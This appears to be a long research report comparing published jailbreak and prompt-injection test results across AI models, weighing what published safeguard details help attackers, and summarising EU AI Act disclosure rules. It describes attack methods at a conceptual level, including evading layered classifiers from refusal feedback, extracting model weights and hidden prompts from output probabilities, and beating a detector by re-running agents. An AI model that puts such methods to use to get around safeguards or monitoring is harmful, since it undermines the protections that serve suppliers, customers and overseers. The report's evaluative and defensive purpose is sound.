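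Suppliers usually combine several protections, but this study mostly tested them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues write that stacking detectors did not stop their attacks, though they still recommend detectors for blocking unsophisticated attackers. Nine of the fourteen authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they were industry insiders even if they were outsiders to most of the defences they tested. The Google researchers among them reported an attack success rate above 90% against Model Armor, a Google product.

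### One message or a whole conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies for the networking company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 harmful prompts as single messages. They also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request, taking on a role or splitting the task into parts. The success rate ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations. Here are some of the results:

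| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally resistant in single-message tests, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations, a difference that a customer comparing only single-message results would miss.

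Conley and Chang attribute the gap between the two columns to the attacker's persistence. This can't be the whole explanation, because all three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single messages. An attacker who can send several messages could start with the one that works alone, so more turns should never lower the attacker's chance of success. The two tests must therefore differ in other ways, probably in the harmful requests they used and in how they counted attacks. These differences may also explain some of the increase for the other models.

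The margins of error are also too narrow because the report treats all the attacks as independent, even though each model had only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each. For GPT-5.4, this gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, but counting each conversation once would give about nine. The difference between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large for this to matter, but the order of the seven models between 11% and 17% could easily be chance.

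Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product would have. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), the study feeds into Cisco's security product, AI Defense, and the researchers said that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protections of this kind. The conclusion may be right, but the study did not test any protections outside the model, and Nasr and colleagues found that outside detectors could be beaten as well.

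### An outside test that found nothing

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards on four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity.

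FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, FAR.AI estimates the cost at more than $14,200, a lower limit based on its unsuccessful search.

OpenAI reports a 59% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber jailbreak tests, which looks worse than FAR.AI's result. The two results are compatible because an attack can succeed on many individual requests without being universal. OpenAI also seems to have tested the model without its surrounding classifiers.

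Expert guidance raised the share of attacks on Grok that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% (63 of 1,000 random attacks) to 77% (385 of 500 guided ones). FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it used only techniques that were already public. The zeros for OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that both had dealt with what was generally known in July 2026, while two of their competitors had not. They don't rule out that a new technique would work.

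### Gray Swan's competition and tracker

The largest public tests of prompt injection come from Gray Swan, the firm behind many of the results in Anthropic's system cards. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate would probably have been higher without the second condition.

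Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). This supports Anthropic's claim that its model was ahead of its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that the model is secure. Participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended, so a longer one would have found more attacks. Gray Swan also reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

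Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks in 78 model reports. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to Opus 5's large lead over every other company's models. The order at the top has since changed. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the December tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon.

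Anthropic had reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in September, which would have put it first. The tracker uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the attacks may have become harder, as they probably did between the July and September editions.

Some models with openly available weights did far worse. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron also came last in Gray Swan's November competition, where only 11.4% of attempts succeeded. That competition included other kinds of attack, and its rate is per attempt rather than within 15 attempts.

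Gray Swan has a commercial stake in what its tests find. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers. Gray Swan uses its competition data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and to improve Cygnal, a filter that it sells to companies. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new funding in May and advertised that 11 recent system cards cite its work. The company benefits if other companies worry about attacks, but it also has reason not to embarrass the developers who hire it.

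The published results show little sign of favouritism. In Gray Swan's July benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared ten times as vulnerable as Anthropic's Opus 5, despite Kolter's position. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its model had the worst prompt-injection result. Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker itself and controls the findings. Dziemian names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes as collaborators on the earlier competition but does not say who funded the $40,000 in prizes.

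### The auto mode test

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default it used to ask the user to approve risky actions, but in auto mode a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). The testers wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

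On 26 August, the researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, with only five runs for each version.

Both results can be correct. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 4% of similar ones. More importantly, Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

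The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With no safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Almost every attack failed without auto mode, so a much weaker classifier would probably have scored zero too.

Rehberger's percentages are imprecise, since three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. They also describe how reliably a finished attack works and leave out the ideas that failed during its development. Neither test measures how long a competent attacker needs to find a working attack, which is what a customer would most like to know.

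Other figures in Anthropic's announcement were reasons not to read the zero as immunity. In a pilot with the safety organisation Apollo Research, the classifier initially missed 12% of planted attacks and still missed 7% after Anthropic had improved it. In another experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands and let the other 11% through. The 1,053 paid testers who approved actions by hand caught only 13.6%. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

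The developer Simon Willison responded the next day that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's September tests with the newer Shade did not settle the matter, because the coding results covered the probes but not the full auto mode.

### Why the figures differ

Testing against a fixed list of attacks is one cause of such gaps, and the MetaSecAlign comparison shows how large its effect can be. A tester can check for this by keeping the service's version and settings the same and letting an attacker adapt. If the attack success rate rises sharply, the original test was too easy.

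Sometimes the two tests examined different things. Turning on reasoning mode halved the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's conversations. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer, compared with 5.83% in review mode. The counting method matters as much as the settings. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 0.5% per attempt in Gray Swan's competition and 2.2% or 11.2% in Cisco's test, while The Decoder quoted 63% from Anthropic's card. These results don't contradict one another, because the 63% is for a hundred tries with strong attacks.

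Training on the benchmark is harder to detect. Gray Swan gives developers some of the successful attacks on their own models so that they can train against them, and holds back others for future tests. A supplier's model could then resist familiar attacks better without becoming much safer against new ones. Nasr and colleagues found this weakness in all three defences that relied on training.

Apollo's pilot shows how to check whether an improvement carries over to new attacks. After Anthropic had improved the classifier using some of the attacks, Apollo re-tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. So the improvement did carry over, at least to attacks of a similar kind. None of the outside tests above caught a supplier training on a benchmark, but the testers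 couldn't see the training data.

Selective reporting leaves the least evidence, because a supplier can commission several tests and publish only the best. Readers can still see which results are absent. VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection in its launch materials for Gemini 3 without giving a number, and that Meta's card had no number either. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included prompt-injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat noted that it did not separate the results by surface. Customers have no reason to assume that a missing figure is good, although its absence does not prove that it is bad.

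Finally, attackers may have improved since the test, as Shade did between July and September. A defence that still stops the old attacker but fails against a new one has not necessarily got worse. Kolter told reporters that attackers were becoming more sophisticated, so customers can expect published figures to keep going out of date.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) asked in a paper's title whether red teaming of generative AI was a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. Citing that paper, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) write in *Security practices in AI development* that red teaming is not a well-defined practice. They also make an argument about what testing can prove.

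Spelda and Stritecky start from ordinary software. A program with just 20 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million possible paths, so testers can try only some of them. To conclude anything about the rest, testers have to assume that errors are distributed in a certain way, and they can't check that assumption. Spelda and Stritecky argue that language models have the same problem, and that jailbreaks and later training that can undo earlier safeguards make it worse. In their view, tests can't support the safety guarantees that governments want, and companies use red teaming and public statements to make their claims acceptable anyway.

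They are right about guarantees, as the twelve broken defences illustrate. But calling the tests theater is a broader claim. If it were generally true, suppliers' tests would rarely produce unfavourable results, outsiders would not confirm the favourable ones, and the results would not lead to fixes.

Since 2025, Anthropic has published unfavorable results for its own models. According to VentureBeat, it reported in its system card that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor against attacks in coding. It also published the high success rates of attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use and on Opus 5 in coding. FAR.AI, using its own attacks, found the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol much stronger than those of two competitors. Apollo's attacks led to a measurable improvement in auto mode.

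Some launch pages claim stronger resistance without giving a number, so customers have to take the supplier's word for it. The auto mode result is harder to judge. Anthropic described the test honestly, including which model the attacks came from, and hired an outside firm to run it. But it used the zero success rate to argue for a new default setting, even though the attacks had almost never worked on the unprotected models. Before relying on a good result, a customer should therefore ask how often the same attacks succeeded with the safeguard switched off. For the newer Shade and Opus 5 in coding, that rate was 91%, so the drop to 18% with the probes on is real evidence of protection, even though 18% looks much worse than zero.

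## Which published details help an attacker, and by how much?

Attackers can read whatever a supplier publishes about its safeguards and attack tests. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century that this shouldn't matter, because a well-made system stays secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Military planners usually assume that disclosure helps the enemy, so they hide as much as they can. An AI service partly resembles both a cipher and a military base, so neither view is enough to determine how much publication helps an attacker.

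### Secrets that can be replaced

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. The second requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret, and this is a short piece of information, such as a long number, that users can easily change. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day. If its security depends on the design of its cipher machines, it has to replace every machine once the enemy has a copy, and it may not find out about the copy for years.

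Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied this rule to computers in general and called it open design: "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend instead on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard. They added that a public design lets reviewers examine it freely and lets sceptical users check for themselves whether the system is good enough for their purpose.

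Staff passwords and customers' access tokens are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, and nobody proposes publishing them. His principle is harder to apply to the model itself, because no short secret separates the requests it should refuse from those it should answer. The weights are the closest thing to a key, since they determine every response, but a supplier can't replace them on the day a copy leaks.

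A supplier should build safeguards that work even when attackers know exactly what they are. Today's safeguards often don't, so it is more important to know how much a published detail would speed up an attacker.

### Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

Advocates of open-source software argue that many readers of the code will find its flaws, and sellers of closed software reply that attackers read it too. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) showed that under fairly reasonable assumptions the two effects cancel out.

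His model starts from the observation that some flaws take minutes to find and others take years. Testers find and remove the easy ones first. After t hours of testing, the rate at which further hours turn up a security failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the software. Suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The testers' t hours are then worth only t/λ, so they leave more flaws behind. But the attacker also works λ times more slowly, which gives

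$$\frac{K}{t/\lambda}\times\frac{1}{\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

For example, if K = 1 and a system has had 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker who starts now will need about 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw. If secrecy makes finding flaws seven times harder for everyone, the testing achieves only as much as about 1,430 hours would without secrecy. The attacker is slowed by the same factor, so the average time to find a flaw is still about 10,000 hours.

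The effects no longer cancel if the testers know the design and the attacker doesn't. In the same example, the attacker would then need 70,000 hours. This is the best argument for withholding details, and it applies fairly well to a closed AI service, where the supplier's staff can examine the internals while outsiders see only outputs.

Anderson doubted that such an advantage would last in ordinary software, because testing by outsiders soon exceeds testing by insiders. Fifty insiders, each 100 times as efficient as an outsider, do as much testing in a year as 5,000 outsiders, but 20,000 outsiders would do the same amount in three months. An AI supplier's advantage may last longer, since many people who find jailbreaks have no reason to report them.

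In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) recalled that he had listed several ways in which real systems depart from his model, though some people had taken his result to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. One of these departures, a very large number of rare flaws, favours the attacker. It is particularly relevant to language models because a harmful request can be worded in far more than a million ways. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand.

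### When does hiding work?

The law professor Peter Swire, who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to reconcile the cryptographers with the military. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, which he named after the settings where they are typical. The examples from AI services below are not his:

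| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that jailbreaks exist | Open source: how many attempts the testers had |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: which behaviour gets an account flagged | Information sharing: the text of an attack that still works |

An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains when hiding works, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but it is much less useful against someone who has seen it before or whose friends have. Hiding therefore works best when attackers can't try repeatedly, can't learn from each attempt and don't share what they learn.

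An AI service meets none of these conditions. Attackers can easily retry, and they learn from each response by seeing whether the service refused. They also share what they learn, which is how FAR.AI could build its tests entirely from public techniques. A supplier can close the accounts of people who attack its service, but an attacker with many accounts can lose a few and continue. Swire similarly argued that software that locks up when someone tampers with it does not deter a hacker with plenty of copies.

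However, Swire observed that a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks makes each attack a first attempt again. The supplier of a hosted service can do this by changing a filter overnight without telling anyone, while the seller of packaged software has to explain a patch to millions of users. How much this helps depends on how quickly attackers adapt. If they need two weeks to get around a new filter and the supplier changes it once a month, they can get through about half the time. The new filter also has to stop the old attacks, which it may not do if it resembles the previous one.

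Hidden monitoring stays useful for longer than a hidden barrier because it gives attackers less feedback. A classifier that blocks requests reveals something each time, while monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards reveals little until the supplier acts on it. Even then, the owner of a closed account can't easily tell which of several hundred requests led to the closure.

### Flaws that are hard to fix

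Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing their views on openness from software security. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics argued that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that holding it back was futile.

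Shevlane and Dafoe argued that software flaws are an unusually favourable case for disclosure. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates spread over the internet. They contrasted this with a flaw in master-key systems, described by a researcher in 2003, that let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publication helped burglars immediately but did very little for building owners.

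They were writing about AI research that people might misuse, rather than a supplier's disclosures about its own defences, and they offered no measurements. But their argument also applies here. A hosted model falls somewhere between software and locks. The supplier can change it in one place, as with a website, but a change often makes an attack less likely to succeed instead of ruling it out. This breaks the assumption in Anderson's model that testers remove each flaw they find. In the extreme case where they can't remove any, openness that makes flaws seven times easier to find makes attackers seven times faster and doesn't help defenders.

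Three of their questions are useful for judging a particular detail:

- Would attackers have obtained it anyway?
- Is it enough to carry out an attack, or does the attacker also need skill, money and other information?
- Can someone turn knowledge of a defence into a way around it? The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output through their own detector and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect.

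Published details most help attackers who can use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. A well-funded intelligence service can probably find a chatbot's weak points on its own. A description of a safeguard's design mainly helps moderately skilled attackers, while a working jailbreak also helps unskilled ones.

### What a confidence score gives away

One of the clearest measurements of what a single detail can reveal dates from 2016. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online services that returned a confidence score with each prediction. Some of them used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With d features, the probability p satisfies

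$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

The attacker chooses the features x and sees p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the weights and b, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Take an invented credit-scoring service with two features. Three queries reveal the whole model:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score returned | ln(p/(1−p)) | What the attacker learns |
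|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

The attacker can now calculate any applicant's score without paying for another query. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would hardly help, because the attacker would still get a close copy, with weights of 1.99 and −0.52.

Returning only "approved" or "rejected" slows extraction but does not prevent it. The attacker can learn only where the boundary between the two answers lies, which depends on two ratios between the three numbers. Each answer gives at most one bit, so finding both ratios to one part in a million takes at least 40 queries instead of three. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted models from labels alone.

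The attacks worked on commercial services. One used 650 queries to Amazon's machine-learning service to recover a model that recognised handwritten digits. It took 70 seconds and cost about seven cents.

A large language model has too many parameters for anyone to recover all of it this way, but an attacker can recover part of it from its output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The final layer converts the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. If h is 1,024 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each answer is a list of 50,000 scores, but all these lists are mixtures of the same 1,024 basic lists. An attacker can find h by collecting a few thousand lists and counting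 how many are independent of one another.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine the two features to work out the remaining probabilities. Carlini and colleagues confirmed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the value for the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack required.

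The practical damage was small, because nobody can run a copy of a model from its final layer alone. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure, and they agreed. Within days, Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate of about 4,096, so attackers would have obtained the detail anyway.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and colleagues (2025) extracted more from the same kind of output. They used probabilities from several steps of a model's answer to reconstruct the hidden prompt that preceded it. In one test, they recovered 60% of prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. This may matter more to a customer than the size of a layer, because the hidden prompt may contain the customer's own instructions to the model.

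*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still lists output probabilities among the things that could reveal a model's size and architecture. It also notes that outside evaluators can use them to get less noisy results. A supplier that removes them for everyone therefore also makes honest testing harder.

### How much does it help to know the defence?

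Most comparisons between weak and strong attackers change several things at once. The adaptive attacker tested against MetaSecAlign, for example, had more computing power and more feedback as well as an attack designed for that defence, so the jump in the success rate doesn't show how much knowledge of the defence helped on its own.

The result for MELON comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing how a defense works. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's task hidden and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest that a planted instruction is controlling it. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues already succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of this check. Using it raised the success rate to 95%, which cut the share of failed attacks by about four fifths.

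McKenzie and colleagues, in *STACK* (2025), measured how much feedback from the target system helps an attacker. They protected a language model with an input classifier and an output classifier, then tested it on requests for help with catastrophic harm. Conventional attacks never succeeded. An attack that dealt with the layers one at a time succeeded in 71% of cases, but the attacker needed to know which layer had blocked a request. A supplier can reveal this unintentionally, for instance by wording refusals differently for each layer. When the researchers developed the attack entirely on a similar system of their own, it still succeeded against the target in 33% of cases. Access to the target therefore roughly doubled the success rate.

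An attacker also benefits from knowing which techniques tend to work. Expert guidance made FAR.AI's attacks on Grok about twelve times as likely to be universal jailbreaks. All the techniques were already public, so the advantage came from knowing how to choose and combine them. A supplier that published a ranking of the techniques that beat its model would give attackers some of that advantage.

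An attacker who can send enough queries can do without most of this information. Davies and colleagues, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), developed an automated attack that learns from each query only whether the classifier flagged it. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and got past the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. Hiding the classifier scores did not prevent the attack, but it did make it conspicuous, because the search triggers many flags before it succeeds. The researchers concluded that suppliers need to look for patterns across many requests, the kind of hidden surveillance that Swire expected to remain useful.

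These studies used different defences and different definitions of success, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate. Still, they suggest that attackers learn at least as much from a live service's responses as from a description of its safeguards. A supplier that publishes a cautious system card but returns a different error message for each filter may be giving attackers information at least as useful as what it left out of the card.

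### Ranking the details

The table below ranks details by how much each would help an attacker, from most to least. The order of the first two and the position of the last are fairly certain, but the middle four could easily change places.

| Detail | What it saves an attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All limits on attempts, and most of the safeguards | Experiments |
| Working attack texts | The whole search for an attack | Experiments |
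| Thresholds and monitoring rules | Trial and error near the limit, and lost accounts | Inference, except for live scores |
| Design of a safeguard | Some failed attempts | One direct comparison; inference if the supplier names only the class |
| Weakest surface | Time spent on the stronger ones | Calculation from published results |
| System prompt | The effort of extracting it | Experiments on extraction; inference on its use in attacks |
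| Aggregate success rates | A preliminary test | Inference |

Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, without classifiers, account limits or monitoring, and can also retrain it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues studied models trained to forget dangerous knowledge. They undid the effects of the best methods within 16 steps of further training.

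A working attack text is worth roughly what it would cost to find another one. FAR.AI estimated that this cost was more than 240 times as high for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5, so publishing a universal jailbreak does the most harm to the best-defended services. It can also harm other suppliers, because attacks that beat a strong model often work on others, as they did in Gray Swan's competition. Once the text is public, the supplier can block that exact wording, which reduces its value, but reworded versions may still work.

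Some published thresholds help an attacker more than others. Knowing that a classifier blocks every request scoring above 0.8 is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores. But if a supplier announces that it reviews any account with more than 50 flagged requests in a day, an attacker can stop at 50. Without the announcement, the attacker would lose some accounts finding the limit. No published study appears to have measured how much attackers gain from knowing such a rule.

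Knowing only the type of safeguard, such as "an output classifier", helps an attacker less than the MELON comparison suggests, because the attacker in that comparison knew how the check worked. Most attackers would guess anyway that a large supplier uses classifiers.

Anthropic has published a specific example of a weakest surface. In its browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 without extra protections, attacks succeeded about six times as often when the fallback model answered as they did overall. An attacker who knew this and could make the fallback answer every time might therefore succeed about six times as often. This estimate is rough because the attacks that triggered the fallback may have been stronger to begin with. In the coding test with the older Shade, the fallback already answered nearly all requests, so the same calculation gives almost no gain.

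Suppliers disagree about whether to publish system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025. Users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt, so a customer shouldn't put a password or an unannounced price in one. It is less clear whether having the prompt helps an attacker succeed more often. The prompt may show which topics the supplier worries about, but it doesn't show how well the model follows the instructions.

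Aggregate attack success rates mainly help attackers choose a target, and an attacker can get much the same information by trying a few known attacks on each service. A low rate may even deter some attackers. Swire pointed out that a high wall, unlike a hidden pit, can deter attackers because they see it from a distance. The details customers need to interpret a rate, such as the attempt budget and the number of scenarios, describe the test and help an attacker even less.

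### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can leave flaws unfixed for longer. According to Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, software companies used to deny that bugs existed and not bother to fix them, until researchers began publishing them routinely. Anderson had similar experiences with sellers of security products, some of whom issued a patch only after the flaw had been on television. His team once gave a company nine months' notice before publication, and its departments spent the whole time arguing about whose fault the flaw was.

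This gives suppliers an incentive to call a detail dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies even more so, because customers can't respond by switching to a competitor. Outsiders also catch errors that a supplier has missed, as Gray Swan did with Anthropic's mislabelled results for Opus 5.

Withholding details also harms customers, who can't guard against a weakness they don't know about. Once Anthropic had disclosed the weakness of its fallback model, for example, companies that build on its API could choose another model or let the blocked task fail. The disclosure may also have helped some attackers, though they could have found the weakness themselves by running enough tests. Customers who saw only Fable 5.1's name on the product would have had no reason to look for it.

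## What does the law require suppliers to disclose, and what may they withhold?

Laws on advanced AI in the EU and several American states require suppliers to tell regulators far more about attacks than they have to tell customers. The broadest is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Margoni and King (2026) write that, under the Act, sensitive details about general-purpose models go to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the information the public needs to hold developers to account goes to everyone. A company that buys an AI service falls between these two audiences. It has a right to instructions or integration documents, but nothing in the Act clearly entitles it to an attack success rate.

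### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure. It calls the supplier of such a system the provider and the customer who uses it the deployer.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. "Robustness" means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a form with missing fields. Resistance to data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and other attempts by outsiders to change what the system does comes under "cybersecurity". A supplier could therefore report that a system has good robustness in the Act's sense without anyone having tested it against attacks.

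Article 15 only requires the supplier to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier has tested and the customer can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it (European Commission, *Article 13*). If a supplier built a high-risk system on Claude Fable 5.1, the weakness of the fallback model would probably be one such circumstance.

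The Act does not make clear whether the "level" of robustness and cybersecurity stated in the instructions has to be a number. The instructions must be complete and clear, and a phrase like "appropriate for the intended purpose" would give the customer almost no information. But the instructions have to state metrics only for accuracy, so a supplier could argue that a description in words is enough for robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models.

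None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

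A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can keep selling units of the same type. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is harder to apply to a hosted service than to a machine, because the supplier may retrain the model or replace a filter every few weeks. Customers and suppliers may well disagree about which of these changes are significant.

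### The most capable general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025. The strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents. Under Annex XI, the documentation must describe the evaluation results in detail, as well as any internal or external red teaming. Developers only have to give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and only when it asks.

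Companies that build on a model receive a different set of documents, which Annex XII describes. The annex lists subjects such as the model's intended tasks, input formats and technical means of integration, but does not list attack tests. Under the Act, these documents should give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a customer could cite that purpose when asking for attack results. Developers should answer such requests within 14 days under a voluntary code of practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They can still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

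The same code explains how developers can comply with Article 55. Its security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has each signatory send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. Among other things, the report contains:

- All evaluation results that are relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests.
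- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.
- The safeguards and their known limitations.
- The system prompt.
- The security measures around the model and the attackers they are meant to stop. One class of attacker in the code is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access.
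- Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

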